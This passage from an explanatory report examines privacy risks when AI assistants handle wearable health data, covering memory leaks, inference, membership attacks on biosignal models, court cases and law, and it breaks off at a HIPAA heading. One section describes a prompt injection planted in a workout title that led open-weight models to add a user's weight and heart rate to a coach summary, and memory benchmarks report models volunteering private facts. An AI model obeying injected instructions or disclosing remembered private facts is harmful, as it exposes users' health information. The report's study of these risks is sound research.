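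The team fixed this and made other changes, then tested the broker on new PHIA questions with the six open-weight models. It now matched the full export at 55% when the researchers scored the questions as worded. Against PHIA's own answers, which count "the last 7 days" as eight days, it still trailed, scoring 40% while the full export scored 47%. The original broker declined questions outside its abilities 84% of the time, compared with 48% for the full export. But 26 of those 60 questions were answerable from the data, so some of this apparent caution was a lack of features.

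Some risks remain even if the gate works perfectly. The operator holds the whole record, and the company that hosts the planner sees every question, which can itself be revealing ("Could my heart rate be up because I'm pregnant?"). Many small answers can together reveal much of the original record. The broker can limit the number of answers per day, but Kodathala and colleagues didn't test that limit. They acknowledge that even a vague answer about HRV or temperature can hint at an illness or a phase of the menstrual cycle.

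### Memory that accumulates across conversations

An assistant's memory extends over-exposure from one conversation to the next. A fact a user mentioned to get advice about sleep can still be in the context months later, when the assistant writes to the user's landlord.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models share such facts only where appropriate. The researchers created ten synthetic people with an average of 147 remembered facts each, about health, money, relationships and other areas. The models received all of a person's facts and wrote messages for about 45 tasks, such as applying for a loan or booking a medical check-up. GPT-5 had labelled which facts each task required and which the message should leave out, from the viewpoints of people with different attitudes to privacy. The researchers counted only the cases in which all these viewpoints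 agreed.

Some of the failures disclosed health facts of the kind a wearable user might discuss. In one, a model asked to explain a change in finances gave a university's financial aid office the date the user's blood-pressure medicine was increased. In another, a loan application included the user's weight loss from 102 to 85 kilograms.

The main score is the share of facts that a model revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them. For GPT-5, this was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran every task five times, it reached 25.1%. Some increase is inevitable with a score of this kind. If a model has a 1% chance of revealing a fact each time, and the occasions are independent, the chance that it reveals the fact at least once in *n* tasks is

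1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>,

which is about 33% after 40 tasks. The score still reflects a real danger, because a user can't take back a disclosure. A further test found an effect that this arithmetic doesn't explain. As the researchers added more facts that a task didn't need, GPT-5's violations steadily increased, while it shared the necessary facts about as often as before.

Instructions to protect privacy helped only by making GPT-5 share less of everything, including what the task required. Models that reasoned before answering did better. These results date from 2025. The frontier models' results in the wearable study suggest that newer models may be more discreet, though that study didn't test long-term memory. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) also points out that many of the synthetic memories make sense only alongside others, and that the public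 dataset lacks many of its labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

Training can make a model more or less likely to reveal facts inappropriately. *It Takes Two* (2026) used the same benchmark on a small model that had revealed about 26% of facts inappropriately after 48 tasks, and training aimed at appropriate disclosure reduced this to below 5%. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how extra training for helpfulness can lead a model to volunteer remembered details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company trying to make its assistant more helpful could therefore make it less discreet.

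### Instructions hidden in the data

A language model receives its instructions and its data as text in the same context, and doesn't reliably tell them apart. Someone who can add text to the data may therefore be able to steer the model, an attack known as prompt injection. Workout titles, notes, calendar entries and shared documents can contain such text, though heart-rate figures can't.

In the running-coach scenario, the user asked for a training summary to give to a coach, and one workout title contained an instruction to add the user's weight and resting heart rate. With the full export, the models included at least one of these in 54 of 75 runs. The frontier models leaked only once in all their full-export runs, so the open-weight models must have leaked in at least 53 of their 60 runs in this scenario, or 88%.

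No run with open tools leaked, but the reason is unclear. The models may not have fetched the title, or they may have read it but not made the further requests needed to find the weight. With the broker, the title never reached the model, because workout titles appear only at level 3 and the coach was granted access only up to level 2.

A planted instruction does harm only if the data can reach someone who shouldn't have it. In this test, the data would travel in the summary sent to the coach. An agent that can send emails, fill in forms or call other services has more ways to pass data on. Kodathala and colleagues scored only the model's final text, so their leak rates don't count data sent out through tools. They cite another 2026 study, *The Claws in Plain Sight*, which found that agents do disclose data this way without authorisation.

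### Joining sensor data with what people say

Chat messages supply the names, places and reasons that a sensor record lacks. A mention of a new baby explains three weeks of broken sleep, and a question about what to pack for a trip to a particular hospital explains a time-zone change.

A chat can also point to a public record that includes the user's name. For example, a woman might ask why her heart rate was so high in Sunday's race and mention the town. Her watch recorded how long she ran, and the organisers published every runner's name and finishing time. If 5,000 runners finished at an even rate over one hour, a time exact to the second would match about 1.4 of them on average. Real finishing times cluster, and she may have stopped her watch a little late, so several runners could match. Her sex and approximate age would shorten that list. The assistant's provider usually knows her name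 already, but anyone who obtained the chat and the workout without her account details could search the race results for it.

Harmless remarks can also combine into a sensitive fact without any outside record. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another. In a third, a directory entry shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. An assistant with access to all three conversations could infer that the user is going to counselling, which no single conversation reveals, and might mention it while writing a packing list.

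The team built 288 synthetic cases of this kind and tested six memory systems, each feeding a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B. They counted a case as a disclosure if at least two of three answers linked the right person to the sensitive service or attribute, the place and the date when the task didn't require it. This happened in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, despite instructions to the model not to volunteer unnecessary private facts. The rate was 22.9% when the model received every past conversation in full.

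Memory systems disclosed less than full histories overall, but they weren't consistently safer. With one system, A-Mem, 15 of the 40 disclosures came in cases where the full history had produced none. Selecting and rewriting past conversations can apparently make a connection either harder or easier to spot.

Shared names and identifiers accounted for much of the connection between facts. When Yang and colleagues replaced them with unrelated labels, disclosures fell from 16.4% to 7.7% of the compared cases with A-Mem, and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another system, MemGPT. The sensitive service, place and date remained visible, so checking each stored item for sensitive content would miss much of the problem. Dates and times could connect facts in a sensor record in the same way, because every heartbeat and every night of sleep has a date and time.

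The main model was weak by late-2026 standards and completed only 14% to 20% of the tasks when it used the memory systems, so these rates may not apply to leading assistants. Disclosures also occurred with every memory system in tests of larger models, up to 31 billion parameters. None of the cases included sensor data, so nobody yet knows how often an assistant would combine a heart-rate record with a conversation in this way.

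### Can a language model infer traits from the numbers?

So far, general-purpose chat models seem poor at inferring traits directly from wearable data. *OpenMHC* tested Gemini models on 32 facts about people, including their age, sex, diagnoses and mood. The models generally did worse than the study's comparison methods, whether they were given no worked examples or a few. Agents built on language models also performed poorly.

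The models may still have learned something about the people. The simplest comparison method already used a person's age, sex and BMI to predict their illnesses, and even the best specialised wearable models failed to beat it on medical conditions overall. Newer chat models may do better.

Specialised models show how much information a chat model may be missing. *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.996 for inferring sex from a day of wrist movement in four large groups. When only the average and spread of the movement were used, the AUROCs were between 0.54 and 0.64. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), a specialised model's estimates correlated with people's true values at 0.92 for age and 0.81 for BMI, where 1 would be perfect.

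A chat model's weakness with raw numbers gives users only limited protection, because an agent can use a specialised model as a tool. VitalAgent, by Zhu and colleagues, already does this. An assistant with a similar tool for age, pregnancy or depression could report what the tool infers, even if it could not read a pulse wave itself.

Most evidence that language models can profile people comes from text and images. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reviews attacks that infer personal traits from online posts or locations from photographs. It cautions that the tests mostly use clean material chosen to contain sensitive clues, whereas real activity is messier. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that everyday chatbot conversations also contain such clues, and that what they reveal can accumulate with repeated use.

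The advertisements a person sees may be the closest comparison to sensor data, since they also build up without the person writing anything. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) found that ordinary language models could infer private attributes from them. But advertisements contain words, and advertisers often choose who sees them based on traits they have already guessed. Heart-rate readings have neither feature, so the finding is weak evidence that models could infer the same attributes from wearable exports.

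No one appears to have tested whether a language model can identify a person from a wearable export alone. Identification may not require that ability, because current models can readily write a short program that matches two records of the same week. Someone with a copy of the data labelled with the person's name could then attempt a match without knowing how to program.

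## Can a trained model reveal whose data it learned from?

Training can leave traces of a person's data in a model, and these remain after a company deletes the original recordings, which complicates any later request for erasure. In small tests on brain signals, researchers could tell without error whose recordings had been used to train a model. A test on ECGs also produced some perfect scores, but its design makes it impossible to tell whether the method recognised the people or the recording equipment. Stored embeddings are a more immediate risk, because a service that keeps them under users' names may be able to match a new, unnamed embedding to a user.

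### Learning from recordings nobody has labelled

Foundation models for heart and brain signals mostly learn either by filling in hidden parts of a recording (masked reconstruction) or by moving the embeddings of paired recordings closer together and those of unpaired recordings farther apart (contrastive training).

The choice of training pairs affects how much a model learns about individuals. *Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (Abbaspourazad, Elachqar and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of pairing the 20 million one-minute recordings behind Apple's pulse model. The main version paired recordings from the same person, and the other paired two altered versions of a single recording. Pairing by person cut the average error in estimating age from 6.6 years to 3.2 and raised the AUROC for sex from 0.87 to 0.99, so the model trained to tell people apart was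 the more useful one. Its embeddings formed a cluster for each person, and the clusters were tighter in a matching ECG model. Eight Sleep's bed-sensor model, described in *BCG-FM*, learned from pairs of nights up to 90 days apart, which encourages a model to keep traits that stay the same in a person for months.

An embedding is much smaller than the recording it is computed from. Apple's model turns 60 seconds of data, or 15,360 readings (64 per second on each of four channels), into 256 numbers. A company can publish such a model, or keep it on a server and return only embeddings or a single score, such as a rating of signal quality. Other developers can then build on the model without receiving anyone's waveform.

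Even so, being in a model's training data may be sensitive in itself. One public ECG collection consists entirely of people with congestive heart failure, so anyone who can show that a woman's data is in it learns her diagnosis. Being in the training data can also reveal where a patient received care, as Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) note in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*.

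To test whether a model was trained on a person's data, known as membership inference, an attacker usually needs some of that person's data already, and a long ECG might reveal heart failure by itself. Membership inference adds most when it reveals something the signal doesn't, such as which clinic the person attended. If a company trains a model on all its customers, membership reveals little more than that they owned the device.

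### Membership tests on ECG models

In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) trained two contrastive models and two reconstruction models on each of five public ECG collections. The attacker has an ECG of the target, cuts it into 10-second windows and sends up to 2,000 of them to the model.

If the service returns only a score, the attacker looks for people on whose data the model performs unusually well. A reconstruction model may fill in hidden stretches more accurately for people it was trained on. A contrastive model may give more similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same window from those people. One method averages each person's 50 highest scores. A second feeds the average, spread, maximum and 90th percentile of all the person's scores into a small neural network, trained on people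 already known to be in or out of the training data.

If the service returns embeddings, the attacker averages each person's embeddings into one and measures how far that average is from the five nearest known members of the training set. This attacker must therefore already have embeddings from some members.

The table gives the AUROC for one model of each kind, where 0.5 is chance. The group sizes are estimates because the paper counts windows, not people.

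| ECG collection | People | Contrastive, score only | Contrastive, embeddings | Reconstruction, score only | Reconstruction, embeddings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-term recordings | 7 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Wearable recordings | 15 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Heart failure | 15 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Arrhythmia | 48 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| High blood pressure | 140 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

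Embeddings revealed more than scores about whose data the contrastive model had learned from, but for the reconstruction model the scores were sometimes more revealing. Hiding the embeddings is therefore not enough to prevent the attack. For the reconstruction model, combining several summaries of the scores raised the attack's AUROC from 0.49 to 0.67 in the largest group but lowered it from 0.94 to 0.72 in the wearable group.

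In the largest group, the embedding attack on the contrastive model detected 26% of members at a setting meant to flag 1% of non-members. If those rates hold, a positive result multiplies the odds of membership by 26. The attack is much better at confirming a suspicion that someone took part than at finding participants in a large population. If one person in a thousand took part, a flagged person has about a 2.5% chance of being a member. If the attacker already put the chance of membership at 50%, it rises to 96%.

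The perfect scores are based on very few people. In both groups that produced them, the detection rates in the embedding test are all multiples of one-seventh, such as 57.1% and 14.3%, so the test apparently included only seven members of each group and about as many non-members. Even if an attack wrongly flagged none of seven non-members, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 35%. Wang and colleagues conclude that leakage is worst in small or institution-specific groups, but the smallest group scored much lower than the two groups of 15.

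### The person or the equipment?

A more serious problem is that the non-members came from other collections, which used different equipment and sampling rates. In the heart-failure test, all the members had heart failure, while the non-members came from collections assembled for other purposes. An attack could separate the two groups by detecting the disease or the recorder, even if the model retained no information about any individual. A useful control would be to run the same attack on a model that was not trained on the heart-failure group's data. If the attack still worked, it would be detecting differences between the groups.

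Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and argue that tracing a recording to a contributing hospital is itself a privacy risk. That is sometimes true, but the weakness still limits what an attacker gains. Someone who holds a recording made on the hospital's equipment may already know that the woman was a patient there. An ECG from her watch wouldn't carry the traces of that equipment, so the attack might fail on it.

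*Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by taking members and non-members from the same hospital collection of electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The models learned to predict the next 80 milliseconds of signal from the previous 400. In each run, the team trained a model on a minute of EEG from each of 20 people and kept 20 others as non-members.

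The attacker also trained 64 comparison models, each on a random half of these 40 people, to estimate how large a model's prediction errors for each person tend to be with and without that person's data in training. The attacker then checked which case better matched the target model's errors, combining the evidence from all of the person's windows. Against the more accurate of two forecasting models, this attack identified every person whose data was used in training, with no false positives, in all five runs. It did so with every error measure tried except trend, which *Membership Inference Attacks Against Time-Series Models* (2024) had introduced.

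This is good evidence that a model of body signals can reveal who was in its training set. But the conditions strongly favoured the attacker, who had the exact minute of data used in training and knew how the team had trained the model. The training set was also tiny, and the attacks became less effective as it grew. They worked less well on models of hourly household electricity use, which Johansson and colleagues attribute partly to the coarser data and partly to electricity use being less distinctive than brain signals. Hourly heart-rate figures are similarly coarse, so people whose hourly figures trained a model may be harder to detect than people whose raw waveforms did.

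### What stored embeddings reveal

Matching an embedding to a person is a different attack, and it works even if the model was never trained on that person's data. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (Tai, 2026) tested it on three EEG foundation models. The attacker averages each known person's embeddings into a reference point, then assigns a new embedding to the person whose reference point is nearest.

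| Model and recordings | People | Correct matches | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIOT, movement tasks | 20 | 95% | 5% |
| LaBraM, movement tasks | 20 | 76% | 5% |
| EEGPT, movement tasks | 20 | 47% | 5% |
| LaBraM, sleep | 13 | 20% | 8% |

Like other linkage attacks, this one requires reference data from named people, in this case embeddings from the candidates. The reference and test windows also came from the same recordings, which makes matching easier. In a related BIOT test, leaving a time gap between the two sets of windows lowered the score from 92% to 82%.

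In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) tested whether people could be identified across sessions from the embeddings of a model trained to recognise emotions from 15 people's EEGs. A simple classifier trained on embeddings from two sessions identified the right person for 48% of EEG windows in a third, compared with 7% for guessing. When Bindra shuffled the names, accuracy fell to chance. The embeddings therefore contain some identifying information that persists between sessions, even though the model was trained for another purpose.

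Adapting a model to a medical task may make its embeddings more identifying. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (Lin, Wu and Jung, 2026) measured how much of the variation in embeddings came from differences between people. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the share was 13 to 89 times what random numbers would produce. Further training on the task raised that share in every case, by 10 to 63 percentage points.

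A service that stores embeddings under user accounts already has the reference set that Tai's attacker needs. One reason to keep embeddings is personalization. *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* (2026), for example, uses retrieved embeddings to tailor a stress detector to each wearer. Suppose a company deletes its users' waveforms, keeps the embeddings in their accounts and gives researchers a second set of embeddings without names. An employee with access to both sets could try to match them. A thief with only the unnamed set would need references from elsewhere. If the company offers the model as a public service, the thief could make a reference by running a named person's recording through it.

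Embeddings that are harder to match to a person may still reveal private information. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) compared five models of brain scans and found that their ranking by how well they matched people differed from their ranking by how much they revealed about sex. A company that tests only whether it can match its embeddings to users could therefore miss what the embeddings reveal about health.

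### Pulse models and language models

No one appears to have published a membership test on a PPG model. The ECG results don't show whether one would work, because the training methods differ. Wang and colleagues' contrastive models learned from altered copies of one window, while Apple's learned from different recordings of the same person, which might make membership easier to detect. But Apple's training set was about a thousand times larger than the largest ECG group, so each person had much less influence on the model. Wu and colleagues tested matching with PPG embeddings but didn't compare different days, so their test doesn't show how well a company could match embeddings stored for months.

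For language models, the closest evidence comes from medical text. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) tested models trained further on patient records. Without privacy protection, an attack on the larger model detected 31% of the patients in its training data while wrongly flagging 1% of others. On a model about a third of the size, it detected 10%. Replacing direct identifiers with pseudonyms lowered the 31% only to 26%, because the attack relied on indirect details.

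A model can also reveal a fact about someone without having memorised their record. Tonekaboni and colleagues tested a model trained to continue hospital records, which consist of codes for diagnoses, tests and medicines. When a record contained a very low count of certain immune cells, the model often predicted HIV, which is a reasonable medical inference. In another case, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts for a 48-year-old whose record mentioned little except falls. To check whether such a prediction comes from memorisation, the researchers change a personal detail such as age. If a small change makes the diagnosis disappear, the model may have memorised an individual's record.

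A membership test found no significant difference between 10,000 records from the training and test groups. A separate test tried to recover sensitive diagnoses from the embeddings and did no better than chance. The second result is only weak reassurance, because the embedding test probably missed information in the model. When the model was given 50 codes, its own continuations predicted the same kinds of diagnosis with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.75.

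Neither study used wearable data, so the rates don't show how often a language model would memorise someone's heart rate or sleep. A table of nightly figures may be harder to memorise than a medical note, because it contains few rare words and resembles thousands of other tables. But in health chats, users also mention names, places and events alongside those figures, so the risk from a model trained on the chats could be closer to that of the patient records.

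## Who has obtained people's wearable data, and what did they do with it?

Police, opposing lawyers, employers, insurers and a company that left its database open on the internet have all held other people's wearable data. In nearly every documented case the data already had a name attached, so nobody had to identify the person by their pulse or by matching unnamed records. AI assistants add to what these parties can obtain because the service also stores the user's questions and the model's answers, which courts have begun to order companies to hand over.

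### Step counts in murder trials

On December 23, 2015, Richard Dabate shot his wife, Connie, in the basement of their Connecticut home. He told police that an intruder had chased her there, killed her and tied him up. Connie was wearing a Fitbit One, which counted steps but had no heart-rate sensor. The Supreme Court of Connecticut's *State v. Dabate* (2025) explains that the Fitbit data conflicted with his account of when the shooting happened and his claim that she had run from the intruder. She came home at 9:18 a.m., and the device stopped registering steps at 10:05.

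A jury convicted Dabate in May 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 65 years in prison that August, according to Court TV's *Husband sentenced to 65 years in Fitbit murder case* (2022). The state's highest court upheld the conviction in March 2025. The Fitbit was only part of the evidence. Home security records also contradicted him, his DNA was on the gun, and a police dog found no scent of a third person. Police knew from the start that the Fitbit was his wife's, but its data helped convict him, so a wearable can expose people who never agreed to wear one.

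Dabate argued that the step data was unreliable. The prosecution's expert had tested Fitbits in peer-reviewed research but couldn't explain the company's secret formula for turning motion into steps. The court held that the expert didn't need to, and accepted evidence that the device had been accurate in tests, especially when worn on the hip. That reasoning about step counts doesn't establish that a heart rate measured at the wrist is accurate while someone is moving, and it gives even less support for the accuracy of a stress score.

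A step count has also helped to clear a suspect. After Nicole VanderHeyden's murder in Wisconsin in 2016, police first arrested her boyfriend, Douglass Detrie. His Fitbit had logged only 12 steps around the time of her death. Investigators later matched DNA from the scene to another man, George Burch, whose phone's location history also placed him there, and a jury convicted him in 2018. The step count alone is a weak alibi, because Detrie could have taken the wristband off. A heart-rate record would have been stronger evidence that someone was wearing it, but not that the wearer was Detrie. Pulse verification could be used in a dispute over the wearer's identity.

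### Heart data as evidence

The heart data in the Ohio arson case came from an implanted pacemaker rather than a wearable. Ross Compton's house burned on September 19, 2016. He said he had packed some belongings, broken a window with a cane, thrown the belongings out and carried them to his car. Police already suspected him when they obtained a warrant for the pacemaker, according to ABA Journal's *Data on man's pacemaker led to his arrest on arson charges*. They retrieved his heart rate, heart rhythms and the demand on the pacemaker before, during and after the fire, according to Casey's *Police charge Ohio man with arson, insurance fraud based on pacemaker data*.

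A cardiologist who reviewed the data concluded that Compton's medical condition made his story "highly improbable". Compton's lawyer argued that the search violated his constitutional rights, but a judge allowed the evidence in 2017 (Fox News, *Man's pacemaker data can be introduced at arson trial*). Compton appealed but died before the appeal was decided or the trial held (Journal-News, *Prosecutor: Man awaiting arson trial in Middletown pacemaker case dies*), so no jury weighed the evidence. A jury's assessment would have helped anyone trying to judge such data, because the cardiologist's conclusion required a much longer chain of inference than one drawn from a step count. A heart rate doesn't show what someone was carrying, and in a person with a pacemaker it may not rise normally with effort.

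Two murder cases in the news in 2026 involved watch or app data, and in both the police already knew who the suspect was. In August, Massachusetts prosecutors presented Apple Watch data from the day Lindsay Clancy's children were killed, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Lindsay Clancy's Apple Watch data reveal?* (2026). In Bellevue, Washington, police accuse a man of strangling his wife and staging the scene. The Tamil-language outlet Maalai Malar (2026) reported that heart-rate data from a fitness app and smart-lock records contradicted his story. He has pleaded not guilty, according to KIRO 7's *Bellevue man accused of killing wife and staging crime scene* (2026).

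### What an assistant adds

When users explain their readings in a chat, those explanations can count as admissions in court. For example, if a woman asks whether last night's drinking explains her heart rate, the chat log contains her admission that she drank, which her watch could not have recorded.

The assistant's answer is also evidence, but it is less reliable than the data. If the model replies that a user's data "is consistent with heavy drinking", that is a guess, but it looks like an expert's finding. A court can require someone to show that the answer is reliable, as happened with the Fitbit data in Connecticut. An employer or a suspicious spouse who reads the chat has no such procedure.

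In *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, Washington Post journalists Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) report finding chatbot logs cited in 12 US court cases over two years. They note that the number of investigations using such logs is unknown, because police and litigants don't present everything they collect. The cases they describe involve typed messages, not synced sensor data. ChatGPT Health had been open to US users for only about five weeks when the article appeared, so these cases are weak evidence of how often health records will appear in future ones.

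The logs reached court by several routes, all of which started with a known person or account:

- **A search of the user's phone.** Police in Missouri suspected a student of damaging 17 cars. He agreed to a search, and they found that he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know it was him. He pleaded guilty and received five years of probation.
- **Discovery**, the exchange of evidence before a civil trial. A teenager sued social media companies over harm to his mental health, and their lawyers put his intimate ChatGPT conversations into the court record. He settled with three companies and dropped the case against the fourth. His lawyers say the logs had no bearing on this.
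- **A report by the AI company.** OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida user who had repeatedly described plans to kill his ex-girlfriend. He pleaded guilty to charges that also covered messages he had sent her, and received eight years of probation.

The teenager's case is the closest to what a health assistant's user might face. Anyone who sues over an injury, stress at work or bad medical advice makes their health part of the dispute, which gives the other side a reason to ask for their chats and perhaps their sleep data. A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*), and his chats are presumably the main evidence.

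Authorities can also request data directly from the company. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. That is a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but it doesn't include chats that police read on a phone.

### Can users keep these conversations out of court?

Conversations with a doctor or lawyer are often legally privileged, so a court normally can't force their disclosure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants similar protection for conversations with AI. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York refused to apply lawyer-client privilege to a fraud suspect's conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, which police had found on his devices under a warrant. Claude is not a lawyer, and the suspect's lawyers hadn't asked him to consult it. *AI Emerging Tech Brief* (2026),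 from the US National Association of Attorneys General, adds that the service's terms allowed disclosure in response to valid legal demands.

Another federal judge, in Michigan, reached a different result that month. A woman without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to prepare her employment discrimination case, and the judge protected her queries and the answers as "work product", meaning material someone prepares for litigation. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026) compares the two rulings. Both concerned people preparing a legal case, so they offer little help to someone who only asked an AI assistant why their heart was racing.

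Deleting a chat gives some protection. OpenAI and Anthropic say they remove deleted conversations from their servers within 30 days in most cases, according to Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*. OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it or if it has banned the account. It had banned the account of the suspect in the February 2026 mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In December, a US judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep that account's conversations confidential and ordered their release with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

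### Twenty million conversations without names

One dispute involves people who were not suspected of anything. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to see how people used ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times's first demand, in May 2025, was for 1.4 billion conversations. The Times also asked the court to make OpenAI keep every conversation, including those that users had deleted. A court order required OpenAI to retain most consumer chats for several months that year.

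The court settled on a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI proposed to search them and hand over only the relevant ones, but a magistrate judge refused. On January 5, 2026, a district judge upheld that decision and rejected OpenAI's privacy objection (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). In March, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of the model's output (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

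OpenAI masked private information in the 20 million conversations and restricts what the Times can copy. The publishers are looking for copied articles and have no obvious reason to identify anyone. Still, removing identifiers from free text is difficult. If masking missed an identifying detail in only one conversation in 10,000, that would leave 2,000 that contain one. Health chats are probably harder to clean than most, because they contain so many indirect clues to who wrote them.

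### Insurers and employers

Wellness programmes collect data with participants' agreement and under their names. In 2018, the US life insurer John Hancock added a programme called Vitality to all its policies. Customers who shared exercise data from a watch or phone could earn gift cards and, in the fuller version, up to 15% off their premiums. Customers who shared nothing could keep their insurance but gave up the rewards.

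A programme's rules determine how much data it has to collect. UnitedHealthcare's Motion programme, offered through employers, paid participants up to about $4 a day in its early form. One goal was 10,000 steps a day, which can be checked with only a daily total. Another was to walk 300 steps within five minutes, six times a day, at least an hour apart. Checking this requires data on when the participant moved, and months of such data would also show when she was probably ill, travelling or working nights.

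Refusing to join a wellness programme can be expensive, which makes joining much less voluntary. West Virginia's insurer for public employees planned to charge people $25 a month, or $300 a year, if they didn't earn enough points in a programme called Go365. The plan became one of the grievances behind the state's 2018 teachers' strike, and officials withdrew the requirement.

Participants also lose track of copies of their data. Bonnett (2026) explains in *Is Your Fitbit Air Health Data Secure?* that an employer's wellness portal linked to Google Health can sometimes keep its own copy, which then falls under the portal's privacy policy. Employers may receive regular summaries of activity. A worker who discusses her health through a company ChatGPT or Claude account may reveal more to her employer than the wellness programme does, because the employer manages the account and some administrators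 can view chats.

Insurers could use wearable data to penalise people as well as reward them, but that possibility isn't evidence that they have done so. *What Clinicians Should Tell Patients About Wearable Devices and Data Privacy* (Pergolizzi, LeQuang and colleagues, 2025) describes assessing health risks as something insurers *could* do with the data. It also warns that companies often share and sell such data without the wearer's knowledge, a practice for which regulators have penalised some health apps.

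### Leaks, takeovers and governments

In June 2021, the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found a database with no password that held more than 61 million records. It belonged to GetHealth, a New York company that collected data from many wearables and apps and passed it on to other businesses. Many of the records came from Fitbit and Apple's health data store, and they included names, birth dates, weight, height, sex and location. GetHealth secured the database after Fowler reported it. One person can have many records, so the number of people affected may be far below 61 million. It isn't clear whether anyone else had copied the data.

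Anyone who had obtained GetHealth's data would not have needed to re-identify people, because the records included their names. GetHealth did much the same job as the connectors that now supply data to AI assistants. Such a company is an attractive target because a single mistake exposes customers of many brands.

A company can also obtain records by buying the firm that holds them. Google, one of the world's largest advertising businesses, gained Fitbit's existing customers this way in 2021, when it completed its purchase of the company for about $2.1 billion. Google had promised European regulators that it would not use European users' health data for advertising for ten years.

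In August 2025, Oura announced a factory in Texas to supply rings to the US Department of Defense. Users then learned that Oura also worked with Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government contracts, and some threatened to throw their rings away. Oura's chief executive, Tom Hale, replied that the Palantir software served only the defence programme, and that neither Palantir nor the government had access to ordinary customers' data. The complaints were about trust and future access, not a known transfer of data.

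### What the same records have done for wearers

The Apple Heart Study, published in 2019, monitored about 419,000 people for irregular pulses. The watch notified 0.5% of them. Of the 450 who then wore and returned an ECG patch, 34% had atrial fibrillation while wearing it. The other notifications weren't all false alarms, since the condition comes and goes, but many people got a worrying notification that wasn't quickly confirmed.

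Public-health researchers often don't need people's names. In 2020, Jennifer Radin and colleagues at Scripps Research improved estimates of flu-like illness in each of five US states by adding de-identified resting heart rate and sleep data from about 47,000 Fitbit users. Kaur (2026), in *From wrist to research*, argues that smartwatch data could also help research on heart disease, where progress in reducing deaths has stalled, if researchers can overcome ethical and practical barriers.

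### Has anyone used a pulse to name a stranger?

None of the court cases, leaks or workplace programmes above depended on recognising someone from a heartbeat or sleep pattern, because the police already had a suspect or victim, insurers knew who their customers were, and GetHealth's database included names.

Warnings about re-identification can make it sound more common than this. Pergolizzi and colleagues write that it can succeed up to 86% of the time with less than five minutes of data. These figures closely resemble results from small laboratory studies, and are not counts of people identified from leaked or purchased records.

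Outside the laboratory, location data has exposed people more than pulse data has. Strava, a fitness app, published a map of its users' combined activity, and in January 2018 analysts noticed that it revealed the outlines of US bases in Syria and Iraq. Pergolizzi and colleagues call this a hack, but Strava had released the map itself. That July, journalists at De Correspondent and Bellingcat used a map from Polar, which makes fitness watches, to find about 6,500 people who had exercised at military bases and other sensitive sites. They then followed these people's other workouts to their homes. The journalists could name individuals from their routes and profiles, without using pulse data.

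It is easier to identify someone from a route than from a pulse recording. A route often ends at the person's home, and anyone can look up an address, but a pulse recording can't identify anyone without a named recording to compare it with. Such comparisons may become easier as more companies hold named recordings of the same nights. They would also be hard to notice, because a data broker that matched an unnamed sleep record to a customer would have little reason to announce it. The customer might see only a higher insurance quote or a strangely well-timed advertisement.

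## Does the law treat this record as health data, biometric data or anonymous data?

The record's legal status depends on the country and on who holds the copy. A smart-ring maker's record of a customer's heart rate and sleep usually falls outside the main US health privacy law. In the European Union, the same record is almost certainly health data and gets special protection. It is rarely biometric data in either place. If the company replaces the customer's name with a code and sends the record to a researcher, EU law may count it as personal data for the company but not for the researcher.

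One example shows how the legal tests differ. A woman wears a sleep-tracking ring for 28 nights, and its maker prepares a research file with one row per night. Each row gives the date, the times she fell asleep and woke up, and her average heart rate. The file contains a random code instead of her name, and the company keeps a separate table that links the code to her account.

### Whom HIPAA covers

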